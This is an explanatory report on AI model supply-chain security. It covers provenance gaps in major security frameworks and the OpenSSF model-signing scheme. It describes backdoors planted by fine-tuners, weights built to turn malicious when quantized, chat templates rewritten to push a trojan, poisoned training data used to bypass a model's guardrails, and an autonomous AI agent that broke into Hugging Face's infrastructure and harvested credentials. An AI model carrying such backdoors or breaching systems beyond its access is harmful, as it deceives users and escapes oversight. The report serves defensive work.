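# Gaps in AI security frameworks: model provenance, cryptographic integrity and untrusted pre-trained models

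## How a model is built and passed on, and where it can be altered

An AI model reaches its users through a supply chain, which consists of the people, organisations, datasets and programs that make, change and deliver it. Training a large model from scratch costs so much that only a few organisations do it. Everyone else starts with a pre-trained model, which somebody else has already trained, and either runs it as it is or trains it further. Several parties may have handled the model before it arrives, and any of them could have altered it, by accident or on purpose. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, argues that traditional security measures alone cannot deal with the risks in this chain, and compares the strengths and limitations of the leading AI security frameworks in dealing with them.

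Most openly published models pass through a model hub, a site that stores and distributes them. The largest hub is Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of models on Hugging Face at more than two million. When the security researcher Düzgün scanned the whole site on 26 November 2026, it held 3.27 million public model repositories (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

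### One company, one download

Suppose a company wants to run a language model on its own servers. It finds an open-weight model, which is one whose publisher lets anyone download the weights. These are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The company finds the original too general, so it picks a version that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. That version needs more memory than the company's machines have, so the company downloads a 4-bit copy, in which each weight takes up about a quarter of the usual space.

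*PRISM* (2026) includes in its experiments a repository called bartowski/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-GGUF, whose name shows the model's history. Meta published Llama, with about eight billion weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it further on answers from its own larger model, R1. An account called bartowski then made compressed copies in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models locally. Three publishers have therefore each released a version of the model, and a company that downloads the file may know nothing about the last of them beyond an account name.

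### Why nobody can review a model line by line

With ordinary software, the company could in principle hire someone to read the source code. A model has very little to read, because programmers write only the code that trains and runs it. Its eight billion weights are numbers set by training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the data. No single weight holds a fact or a rule that a reviewer could look up.

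Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, distinguish "symbolic" artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour an inspector can work out from their contents, from "trained" artifacts, whose behaviour inspection alone does not reveal. A downloaded model usually contains both. The weights come with a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and often a chat template, a small human-readable program that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model receives.

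Ordinary software has a second safeguard, which also fails for models. If a developer publishes the source code and build instructions, an outsider can rebuild the program and compare the result with the official one, byte for byte. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in one recent version of Debian, a large Linux distribution, pass this test. Model training does not reproduce exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order varies with how the processors schedule their work. These differences compound over millions of steps. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines therefore produce different weights even without tampering, so a mismatch is not evidence of it.

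### Eight places where someone could change something

Security specialists usually divide harm into failures of confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality fails when someone sees what they should not. For example, Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model onto public sites. Availability fails when people cannot use a system, such as when a provider withdraws a model that a customer's product depends on. Integrity fails when someone changes a model, its data or its training systems without permission. Integrity is the main concern for a model whose weights are already public, and it can fail every time the model is passed on.

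The chain begins with the training data. An outsider can tamper with it without breaking into anything, because much of the text comes from the web. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can plant material on pages that crawlers will later collect. An insider with write access to the data store can edit the text directly, and so can a compromised cleaning tool. Whoever decides how much data comes from each kind of source also has influence. The Coalition gives the example of a mixture with 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. The company in the example can seldom check any of this. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

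A model can also be altered through its training code and the libraries that code depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that AI systems commonly use and found that they depend on 11,508 further packages, with about 392 million lines of code in all. A maintainer of one of these packages, or someone who stole the maintainer's password, could change what runs on the training machines. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the main Python repository. It imitated a component of the PyTorch training library and stole data from the machines that installed it. Early in 2026, attackers got into the automated build system of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and published a release that sent out users' cloud credentials. Both attacks targeted secrets, not model weights, but hostile code on a training machine could as easily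 alter the data or the model.

During training, the software regularly saves the weights to disk as checkpoints. Different teams often handle the initial training, later tuning and deployment, and the files are kept in shared storage between stages. A storage administrator, or any employee with overly broad permissions, could replace a checkpoint with an altered one. Later training would then build on the altered version, and the released model would include the change.

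Publishers normally apply cryptography when they release a model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest, which in practice changes if any byte of the file changes. A manifest lists a model's files with the digest of each. A signature on the manifest is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a given key or identity approved that list. NVIDIA signs manifests this way for its own hub, the NGC catalog. Anyone who checks the signature and digests can then detect later changes to the files. But the signature covers the files as they were when the publisher signed them, including any alterations made before release.

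The fine-tuner comes next and can change the model in any way. Some methods change every weight, while others, such as LoRA, leave the original weights alone and add a small, separately trained "adapter". Either way, a dishonest fine-tuner could train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that usually appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The original publisher's signature can't reveal this because it doesn't cover the fine-tuner's changes. Models can also be derived by merging, which combines the weights of several models, or by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Deriving models from other models is now routine and can continue for many generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models and found that fine-tuning lineages vary widely in size and shape. According to Hugging Face figures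 reproduced by Constellation Research, 151,448 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen alone, with about 180 to 210 more added each day in the first seven months of 2026.

The 4-bit copy is also a derived model, and it is probably the easiest handover to overlook. Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. The converter divides the weights into small blocks and picks a scale for each block. It then replaces each weight with a 4-bit code, which can take only sixteen values, so that scale times code comes close to the original number. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0683 becomes code 7, which is then used as 0.07. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and somewhat over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Some converters also use an importance matrix, a set of measurements from running the model on sample text, to decide where rounding errors matter most.

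The converter rewrites nearly every number in the model and is usually not the publisher. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) describes converters as registry staff or community volunteers. In a count by Longpre and colleagues, one of these intermediaries, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any AI company. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used in the conversion.

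The uploader can replace a file on the hub at any time, and so could the hub's staff or an intruder. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Only a user who had kept a file's digest from before that weekend could confirm this independently for that file. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which would put the two hubs named here under one owner.

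The last place the file can be altered is the company's own disk. An administrator or malware could change it there, but a mix-up between versions is more likely. The bartowski repository offers the same model at six levels of compression, from 8 bits down to 2. *MemVanta* (2026), which covers running such files on ordinary processors, warns that "same model" does not identify a specific file once several conversions exist, and recommends recording the exact file name, size, digest and source.

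### Three questions that people run together

Before running the file, the company will want to know whether it can trust it. That is really three questions, and different evidence answers each:

- Is this the file the publisher released?
- How was it made?
- Is it safe to run?

One reason to check a model's publisher is that a repository can imitate a genuine release. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository contained a script that fetched password-stealing malware onto Windows machines, and it had passed 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down. Comparing its files with OpenAI's would have exposed the imitation.

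But a file can be exactly what its publisher released and still be malicious. Düzgün found two GGUF models from one uploader with a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a region that model-running software never reads. On 26 November 2026 the uploader rewrote the chat templates so that each model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which unpacked the trojan. A download would have matched the uploader's digest both before and after the change. Such cases look rare, since the scan found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them.

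In the running example, "the publisher" could mean Meta, DeepSeek or bartowski. A signature from bartowski would show that the file came from bartowski, but not that it is a faithful conversion of DeepSeek's weights, because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a cheating converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file.

A model's provenance covers who made it, what data, code and earlier models they used, and what steps they followed. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), guidance from Google's security office, advises collecting enough information to show where a model came from, who trained or changed it, and which datasets and source code went into it. This information can take the form of an attestation, which is a signed statement about the model, or an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. Few organisations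 seem close to doing this. In a survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 78% reported limited or partial sight of their own AI supply chain, but with only 18 respondents this is very weak evidence.

A stronger method for a quantized copy is re-derivation, which means repeating the conversion from its stated inputs and checking whether the output matches byte for byte. Patodiya did something close to this with five files from the official library of Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally. All five matched her own conversions of the original weights in every tensor (one of the large tables of numbers that make up a model). Their origin was about as clear as it could be, yet none of the five solved any of 164 programming tasks, because rounding to so few bits without an importance matrix had ruined these particular small models.

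That was an accident, but *Mind the Gap* shows how to do it deliberately, by training weights that look harmless at full precision and become malicious when quantized. An honest converter with accurate records would then produce a malicious copy, and re-derivation would confirm that the conversion was correct. Such a match also doesn't identify the uploader, since anyone can run the same recipe on the same weights. Patodiya's comparison excluded the file's metadata, which was reasonable for her purpose, but a GGUF file stores its chat template there, so a file whose weights match perfectly could still contain a poisoned template.

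A company can run a scanner, a program that looks for hostile code in a model file before anything loads it, and try the model on its own tasks, but neither check establishes who made the file or what went into it. Many community files would do well on these checks. Patodiya tested 22 from popular Hugging Face repositories and found that 20 worked properly, though she tested only function, and a backdoor waiting for its trigger would have passed. The company may later need to know where its model came from. In late 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion and many models derived from it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the models affected. A company running one of them might have had no complaint about its behaviour and no way to find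 out that the problem was in its supply chain.

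## What the main AI security frameworks cover and what they leave out

A company that wants to avoid inheriting such a problem would normally start with an AI security framework, a published guide to attacks on AI systems and, usually, defences against them. In June 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI warned that the leading frameworks give little help with the supply chain. It named Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), Microsoft's AI Security Bug Bar, and ATLAS, in which the American research non-profit MITRE catalogues attacks on AI. It also mentioned the AI Exchange, a guide from OWASP, a software security foundation.

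The Coalition wrote that the frameworks typically address threats to models already in use and neglect flaws introduced during development. It said that model provenance, cryptographic integrity checks and pre-trained models from untrusted sources get too little attention.

### The charge and its missing evidence

According to the Coalition's summary, the paper evaluates each framework's strengths and limitations. But the paper has only about one sentence on each framework and a short paragraph of faults that all of them supposedly share, with no example from any of them. It also contains an unfilled placeholder, "PROVIDE REFERENCE TO REPOSITORY OF ARTIFACTS", even though the Coalition's governing board had approved it. The Coalition also wrongly describes the Bug Bar as providing mitigation strategies for the issues it lists. A bug bar is a scale for rating how serious a reported flaw is,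 and Microsoft's contains no mitigations.

None of this makes the charge false, but it does mean that the only way to assess it is to open the frameworks. "Insufficient attention" is also too vague to test, so it helps to put four narrower questions to each one:

- Does it name the threat?
- Does it require a specific control, meaning a measure against that threat?
- Does it specify what evidence would show that someone has applied the control?
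- Does it specify who checks, and what follows if the check fails?

If a framework only names the threat, the company with the 4-bit file from bartowski has a reason to worry but isn't told what to do. A control gives it a task, but unless the framework also specifies what evidence the company must produce and who checks it, customers can't tell whether the company did the task, and nothing happens if it didn't.

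### The threat was already on the lists

Two Microsoft documents could be the Bug Bar. The older one, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), is a table for engineers who sort incoming reports of AI security problems. Its "Attack ML Supply Chain" row describes the usual practice of adapting an existing model from a "model zoo", an older name for a model hub. An attacker who alters a model there harms everyone who later downloads it. Microsoft's engineers had described this risk of untrusted pre-trained models five and a half years before the Coalition called it a gap.

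MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has had an entry for supply-chain compromise since May 2021, with a separate sub-entry for models. The sub-entry describes a victim who, roughly like the company in the running example, downloads a model from an outside source and tunes it on a smaller private dataset. The attacker has either hidden ordinary malware in the file or altered the model by AI-specific means. MITRE gives the entry its highest maturity grade, "realized". The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) maps its own supply-chain guidance to the entry.

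SAIF, which Google introduced in 2023, divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. Google (2025) counted 15 risks in the framework, each matched with controls. One of them, "Model Source Tampering", covers an adversary who changes a model's source code, dependencies or weights through a supply-chain or insider attack, according to the wording reproduced by the company LatticeFlow AI. The August 2025 edition of OWASP's *AI Exchange* includes a threat called "supply-chain model poisoning" and a control for managing the supply chain.

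All four frameworks cover bad pre-trained models, so the Coalition was wrong if it meant that they had overlooked them. Its complaint about emphasis is stronger. OWASP's 2025 table of contents gives 24 pages to attacks on a model through its normal use and 21 to attacks during development. Within those totals, supply-chain model poisoning gets less than a page, while evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to make a finished model produce a wrong output, gets 13. Page counts are a crude measure, though, and there may be more to say about evasion, which researchers have studied for much longer.

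SAIF focuses more on the running system. Only three of its 15 risks, judging by their descriptions, are mainly about how a model is made: data poisoning, unauthorised training data and source tampering. The others concern things like theft, user data, malicious prompts and the behaviour of the deployed application.

MITRE has extended ATLAS since the Coalition wrote. In July 2026 it revised its entry on unsafe AI artifacts, which now covers chat templates, tokenizer metadata and configuration files as well as the model itself. MITRE also explains there that an attacker needs no software vulnerability, because a program that runs models will process a hostile template as its designers intended. The uploader whom Düzgün caught used templates this way in late November 2026, almost four months after MITRE described the method. ATLAS also describes a "rug pull", in which an attacker publishes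 a genuine software package, waits for it to gain users and then releases a malicious version.

### What the frameworks ask of a user

The Bug Bar is excluded at the second question because it is designed to rate flaws and has no controls. The other three have some controls.

Google lists four controls for Model Source Tampering: secure tooling, access control, an inventory and integrity management. Integrity management means making all data, models and code that go into a model "verifiably integrity-protected" during development and deployment. This comes close to the cryptographic checking that the Coalition found missing, but the control doesn't specify a method, so an organisation could read it as requiring signatures or decide that locked storage and an access log are enough.

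The inventory control requires an organisation to list and track its data, code, models and transformation tools. The company in the running example would list the 4-bit file and perhaps llama.cpp, but the control's text doesn't require it to record who converted the file or what it was converted from. Newcomers are most likely to encounter SAIF through Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, which has thirteen questions, none of them about where a downloaded model came from.

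ATLAS does better on this point. According to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, its mitigations for supply-chain compromise include "Verify AI Artifacts" and an AI bill of materials, the latter on the grounds that it can help users spot untrustworthy components. Together, these two address provenance and integrity. MITRE's defensive work looks unfinished, however. Its companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve, but the D3FEND page for *AI Supply Chain Compromise* has no such objects yet, and therefore no connected defences.

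OWASP has the most detailed advice. The August 2026 version of its *Development-time threats* recommends keeping a record of where each model and dataset came from, including the lineage of pre-trained models, with hashes to identify the exact copy. The record should also cover training data, software dependencies and the team or supplier responsible, and OWASP suggests updating it at every major release or change of dataset. OWASP also recommends hashes, signed attestations and periodic audits to verify what suppliers send.

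For models from less trusted sources, OWASP also suggests checking the file format before loading, listing the model's layers to look for unexpected ones, and running the model in isolation while watching its network activity. It counts LoRA adapters as supplied models too and warns about model conversion services. Someone could have altered the company's file at either of these handovers, among others.

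The AI Exchange therefore addresses all three of the Coalition's subjects, but mostly with suggestions rather than requirements. OWASP writes that techniques "include" hashes and that untrusted models "may warrant" more assessment, so a reader could skip nearly all of it and still claim to be following the guide. The exception is a passage on AI agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions with other software. There OWASP tells developers to keep a bill of materials that includes model versions, to sign components at origin, and to reject any deployment whose signatures fail or whose contents differ from the approved list. It treats anything without verifiable provenance as untrusted. A company that applied this rule strictly would probably have to reject most community conversions, given how little Liu and Tsai found recorded about them.

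OWASP's AI Exchange is out of date on model signing. It still states that no standard exists for signing a whole model along with its tokenizer and configuration files, and that a group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is working on one. OpenSSF has since released that specification. A security team that relied on the AI Exchange alone could conclude that there was no signing standard it could ask its suppliers to follow.

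### Evidence, checkers and consequences

The table applies the four questions to the 2026 versions of SAIF, ATLAS and the AI Exchange, and to Microsoft's 2019 and 2023 documents.

| Framework and subject | Names the threat? | Specific control? | Evidence of compliance? | Who checks, and what follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF: provenance | Partly, for training data | Inventory of models, data and code | A "yes" on a questionnaire | The user; nothing |
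| SAIF: integrity | Yes | Verifiable protection, with no method named | A "yes" on a questionnaire | The user; nothing |
| SAIF: third-party models | Partly, as supply-chain tampering | None of its own | None | Nobody |
| ATLAS: provenance | Only within supply-chain compromise | AI bill of materials | None | Nobody |
| ATLAS: integrity | Yes | Verification of artifacts | None | Nobody |
| ATLAS: third-party models | Yes, since 2021 | Bill of materials and verification | None | Nobody |
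| Bug Bar: provenance | No | None | None | Nobody |
| Bug Bar: integrity | Yes | None | Proof of a flaw only | Microsoft, for its own products; a fix |
| Bug Bar: third-party models | Yes, in 2019 | None | None | Microsoft, for its own products; a fix |
| AI Exchange: provenance | Yes, as false or incomplete claims | Records of origin and lineage | The records themselves | The user; rejection, for agents |
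| AI Exchange: integrity | Yes | Hashes and signatures | A matching hash or valid signature | The user; rejection, for agents |
| AI Exchange: third-party models | Yes | Supplier review, file inspection, isolated test runs | No pass mark | The user; nothing stated |

The two columns on the right are mostly empty, and the entries they do contain are weaker than they look. For SAIF, the evidence is the user's own answers to thirteen questions. One is whether the organisation can ensure that nobody tampers with its data, models or code without detection. This is hard to guarantee, but a respondent needs only to answer yes. Enough such answers move a risk into a list headed "Risks which you have mitigated". Google does not collect the answers and disclaims liability for how people use the results. This is reasonable for a tool that Google offers as a conversation starter, but no customer or auditor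 could rely on the outcome.

The hashes and signatures that OWASP recommends are better evidence, because a program can check them and stop a deployment if the check fails, but the user still decides whether to run that program.

Microsoft is the exception in having an actual checker, its security response centre, which assesses reports about its products and issues updates. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) requires a report of poisoning to show an effect on the final model that would not otherwise be there. A report of a backdoor must show that the backdoor survives into the finished model and that particular inputs can trigger it. A later severity table from Microsoft rates such a flaw as critical if the model makes decisions or generates content for other people, and as low if only the attacker is affected. But this process applies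 only after someone has found a flaw in a Microsoft product. It gives no assurance about a model in which nobody has found one, and it does not cover a file from a stranger's repository.

The Cloud Security Alliance's newer *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* makes the customer responsible for checking. The customer's audit policies should include validating that a provider's attestations meet the customer's own objectives, and should also cover the provider's subcontractors. This could work for a bank buying a model from a large vendor. It is less useful to someone who downloads a model from an account like bartowski, because they have no contract with the uploader, who may not have issued any attestations to validate.

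The Coalition's own paper has the same gap. Its table of training risks includes "Model Weight Tampering" and recommends access controls and cryptographic signatures to prevent it. The table has columns for the threat, its description, the mitigation and the impact, but none for evidence or for who checks the mitigation.

### Why the gaps are where they are

These lists cover provenance poorly, partly because of how people compile them. ATLAS follows an intruder step by step, from reconnaissance through first access to final damage, and lists supply-chain compromise as one way to gain that access. The Bug Bar starts from flaws that outsiders report in working products. Both methods suit attacks, but failing to record which dataset went into a model is not an attack, so a catalogue of attacks has no obvious place for it.

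Microsoft's 2023 classification has no row for a compromised model hub, although its 2019 predecessor had one. It puts direct changes to stored weights under the existing heading "Tampering". Ignorance of supply chain risk probably doesn't explain the missing row. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) had already warned that relying too much on academic research into fooling models oversimplifies the problem, and that securing a model means securing its whole supply chain.

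A second difficulty is that much of the advice is for people who deploy models but can't see how they were made. Weights must be protected at the time someone tries to alter them, and OWASP concedes that this "is not in the hands of the one who obtained the model". The user can only manage suppliers and attempt repairs, such as training the model further on clean data to overwrite a possible backdoor.

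Plexal and GCSCC also found that organisations increasingly depend on AI components outside their direct control, which makes provenance hard to trace. Only the publisher can create provenance records, so a deployer can only ask for them. OWASP adds that false or incomplete records limit what tracing provenance can achieve. A stronger framework would have to place duties on publishers, which a voluntary guide for users is poorly suited to do.

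A third explanation is that the field has worried more about theft than about tampering. Banerjee and Aarne made this case in *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They argue that confidentiality gets some attention, citing RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Market pressure protects availability, because customers notice at once when a service stops, but integrity has no comparable support. They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

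Banerjee and Aarne also give an example of how little an attack can require. In 2025 a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", working alone and without access to any DeepSeek system, planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used in training its R1 model. Users could then exploit the text to get past the model's safety guardrails. The defences Banerjee and Aarne propose include tamper-proof logs, auditable records of training data, and examination of the finished model for hidden behaviour. They consider all of these underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will change that.

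They may well be right about research and investment, but the four frameworks don't show the same bias. Google lists the same four controls for model theft and model tampering. Microsoft's severity table gives its top rating both to extracting a confidential model and to poisoning one that other people use. The first two explanations therefore account for more of the gap in these documents. Developers do have more reason to pay for defences against theft, because they are the victims. When someone tampers with an open-weight model, most of the harm falls on users the developer has never met.

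### How much of the gap is a division of labour

Defenders can fairly reply that the frameworks were never meant to be used alone. Microsoft described its 2023 classification as an addition to its existing rules for ordinary software, which already covered altered files. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach* lists reviewing, testing and controlling the supply chain among the software practices that inspired SAIF. Google also says SAIF helps with meeting general standards, including the secure software framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

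*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a separate Google document, contains the detail that SAIF lacks and most of Google's advice on the subject. It has sections on tampering, model provenance, data provenance, signing and SLSA, a scheme of graded requirements for software build records. OWASP also spreads its advice across documents. Its separate top-ten list of risks for language-model applications recommends a signed AI bill of materials, according to SC Media.

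In *General controls*, OWASP advises organisations to extend their existing secure development practices, and says there is "no need for an isolated secure development framework for AI". It also notes how far existing standards cover each of its controls. It judges that the international standards on supplier security fully cover supply-chain management, except that they omit some AI-specific features and lack controls on data provenance.

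Leaving general security controls to other documents deserves more credit than the Coalition gave it. A company with a mature security programme already vets suppliers, restricts access to storage and checks the signatures on its software, so repeating those instructions in every AI document would add little. Other documents already covered some of what the Coalition calls missing.

OWASP notes that supplier standards can lack controls on data provenance, which is one of the main things a model's user would want to know about. It also warns that traditional supply-chain management may not fully cover the notebooks and specialised tools people use to develop models. Google Cloud cautions against applying risk models from ordinary software to AI unchanged, partly because version control is less mature for datasets than for code. Nor can anyone check a training run by repeating it, as they can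 with much ordinary software. The general standards and the AI frameworks each rely on the other for part of the job, and neither covers the history of a set of weights.

The Coalition's criticism is about half right when applied to today's frameworks. If it meant that nobody had named the risk of pre-trained models from untrusted sources, it was already wrong in June 2025, and OWASP now gives practical advice for dealing with that risk. The criticism about cryptographic integrity still applies to SAIF, which doesn't specify a method, and to the Bug Bar. It no longer applies to OWASP, although OWASP's remark about standards needs updating. The Coalition's case is strongest on provenance, because ATLAS and the AI Exchange both recommend records but neither gives users a way to check whether a record is true.

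The larger problem, which the Coalition for Secure AI didn't mention, is that a publisher could ignore all of these frameworks without consequence, and a user could claim to follow them without producing any file that an outsider could inspect. Of the measures the frameworks recommend, a signature comes closest to providing such a file. The Coalition's later paper, *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains*, takes this up by proposing that publishers sign their claims about a model so that customers can automatically reject models without signed claims.

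## Signing a model and checking the signature

A signed claim about a model is of little use if someone can change the model afterwards, so the set of model files should be signed first. OpenSSF published its Model Signing (OMS) specification for this in June 2025, the same month that the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) complained about missing integrity checks. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes what a signature contains. CoSAI recommended the format three months later, and its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains most of the design choices.

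### From a folder of files to one signature

Ordinary signing tools hash one file from start to finish and sign the digest. A model is usually a folder, in which the weights may fill several files beside the tokenizer and configuration. A publisher could sign each file separately, but users would then have to collect and check a pile of signatures. Someone could also combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, both validly signed, into a model that the publisher never released. OMS makes one signature for the whole folder. The signing program works as follows:

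1. It hashes each file, for example with SHA-256, a hash function whose digests are 256 bits long. It can cut a very large file into chunks and hash those separately.
2. It builds the manifest by listing each file's name with its digest.
3. It puts the manifest into a canonical form, meaning one agreed way of writing it. A signature covers exact bytes, so two programs that listed the same files in a different order would otherwise disagree about whether it was valid.
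4. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a format for recording the steps of a software supply chain, and its statements tie files to digests, with room for further claims.
5. It puts the statement in an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) and signs it with the private key. The signature also covers a label for the type of content, so nobody can present it as a signature on another kind of document.
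6. It adds whatever users need for checking, such as a certificate that names the publisher, and saves everything in a small file called a Sigstore bundle.

For files f₁ to fₙ and a hash function H, the manifest M lists each file's name with its digest H(fᵢ). If we ignore the label, the signature is Sign(private key, M). Signing processes only M, which stays small however large the weights are.

The bundle is a separate file stored beside the model. CoSAI decided against storing the signature inside the model file because every model format would then need its own extension. A publisher can also upload a separate file to any hub, including one that doesn't support signatures.

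CoSAI wants publishers to sign models as soon as possible after creating them, because an insider could alter the files between training and release. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature when a model reaches a hub, when a company chooses it for deployment, and when anyone uses it as the starting point for another model.

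### Checking the name before the mathematics

An attacker who alters a model's weights can build a new manifest, sign it with their own key and upload the result, and the signature and digests will all verify. CoSAI therefore tells users to check first that the signer's identity is on a list their organisation accepts. The checking program should then verify the signature on the manifest, hash the files on disk again and compare each digest with the signed one. If the statement contains further claims, the organisation checks those against its policy last.

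For signatures made through Sigstore, a signing service described below, the OMS command-line tool requires the user to enter the signer identity they expect and the login service that confirms it.

The company in the running example would need to decide in advance to accept files from bartowski and find out which signing identity belongs to bartowski. It should get the identity from somewhere other than the repository it is checking, because an impostor would also control the repository's description. OMS doesn't help with this step. A large publisher can post its signing identity on its own website, but a volunteer converter may have nowhere outside the hub to post one.

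### One changed byte

Suppose a toy model has three files, each short enough for a reader to recompute its digest. The configuration file contains only the text "abc", the tokenizer "test" and the weights "hello". The publisher signs a manifest of the three files. Later, someone with access to the disk changes the "h" in the weights to "H", which alters one bit.

| File | Content when signed | Digest in manifest begins | Content on disk | New digest begins |
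|---|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | abc | ba7816bf | abc | ba7816bf |
| tokenizer.json | test | 9f86d081 | test | 9f86d081 |
| weights.bin | hello | 2cf24dba | Hello | 185f8db3 |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because nobody has changed it. The check fails at the third file, where the two SHA-256 digests look nothing alike.

If the attacker edited the manifest to list the new digest, the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker would need the publisher's private key to sign it again as the publisher, and a signature in the attacker's own name would fail the identity check. Finding other harmful weights with the original digest would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is infeasible.

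The easiest attack is to delete the signature file, which works on any user who accepts unsigned models. An attacker can also leave the three files unchanged and add a fourth, such as a script that the loading software will run. To prevent this, the checking program has to reject any file the manifest doesn't list. CoSAI suggests that hubs do the same with uploads.

The check shows which file changed, but not why. Correcting a typo in the configuration makes the check fail, just as inserting a backdoor does. A legitimate quantized copy also fails, because every weight file differs from the original.

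### Lasting keys and short-lived certificates

Traditionally, a publisher signs with a private key that it keeps for years. This works without an internet connection, and users need only the matching public key to check a signature. But anyone who steals the private key can sign as the publisher until the publisher notices, revokes the key and informs every user.

Sigstore, a service that began with open-source software, uses a new key for each signature. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or the automated training job first gets an identity token from a login provider. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the signer can then discard the private key.

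Users may want to check that signature years after the certificate has expired. Sigstore therefore records the signature and certificate in a public, append-only log, and the publisher's bundle includes proof of the entry. The user's program checks whether the certificate was valid when the entry was logged.

The log does not stop a rogue insider from releasing new models as if the company had signed them, although Sigstore also claims that it does. An insider who can log in as the company's release system can still get a genuine certificate and signature. The log makes the signing public, but somebody at the company has to read the log and recognise an entry that shouldn't be there.

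Sigstore also shifts trust to the login provider, the certificate authority and the log operator. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can sign models until the publisher recovers it. The trade is probably still worthwhile for most publishers, since people notice a hijacked account sooner than a copied key. A laboratory that doesn't want its unreleased work to appear in a public log can run a private instance of Sigstore.

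OMS also accepts conventional certificates, self-signed certificates, and bare keys with no name attached. With a bare key, a successful check shows only that the holder of that key signed the manifest, so the user must already know whose key it is.

### What it costs to hash a model

To sign or check a model, a program has to read every byte of it. Gan and Ghodsi timed the hashing of GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.6 billion weights, on an ordinary processor (CPU). It took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, compared with 34 seconds to save the model to disk. At the slowest rate, the 16-gigabyte original in the running example would take about 48 seconds, and a 700-gigabyte model about 35 minutes. A company that checked once after downloading would hardly notice the delay. However, CoSAI recommends a second check just before loading, which would noticeably slow a service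 that often restarts large models.

Part of the delay comes from how functions like SHA-256 work. They go through a file block by block, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. A Merkle tree removes this dependency. The program hashes all the blocks independently, then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest is left, called the root. For four blocks with digests h₁ to h₄,

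root = H( H(h₁‖h₂) ‖ H(h₃‖h₄) ),

where ‖ means writing one digest after the other. Changing any block changes the root.

Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to run this on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of small calculations at once and already hold the weights when a model runs. Sentry uses blocks of 8,192 bytes, so the 8.6 gigabytes of GPT2-XL become about a million blocks, which about twenty rounds of pairing reduce to the root. If one block changes legitimately, the program redoes only the twenty or so hashes between that block and the root. Sigstore's log uses the same structure, so proving that an entry belongs to a log of a billion entries takes about thirty digests rather than a copy of the log.

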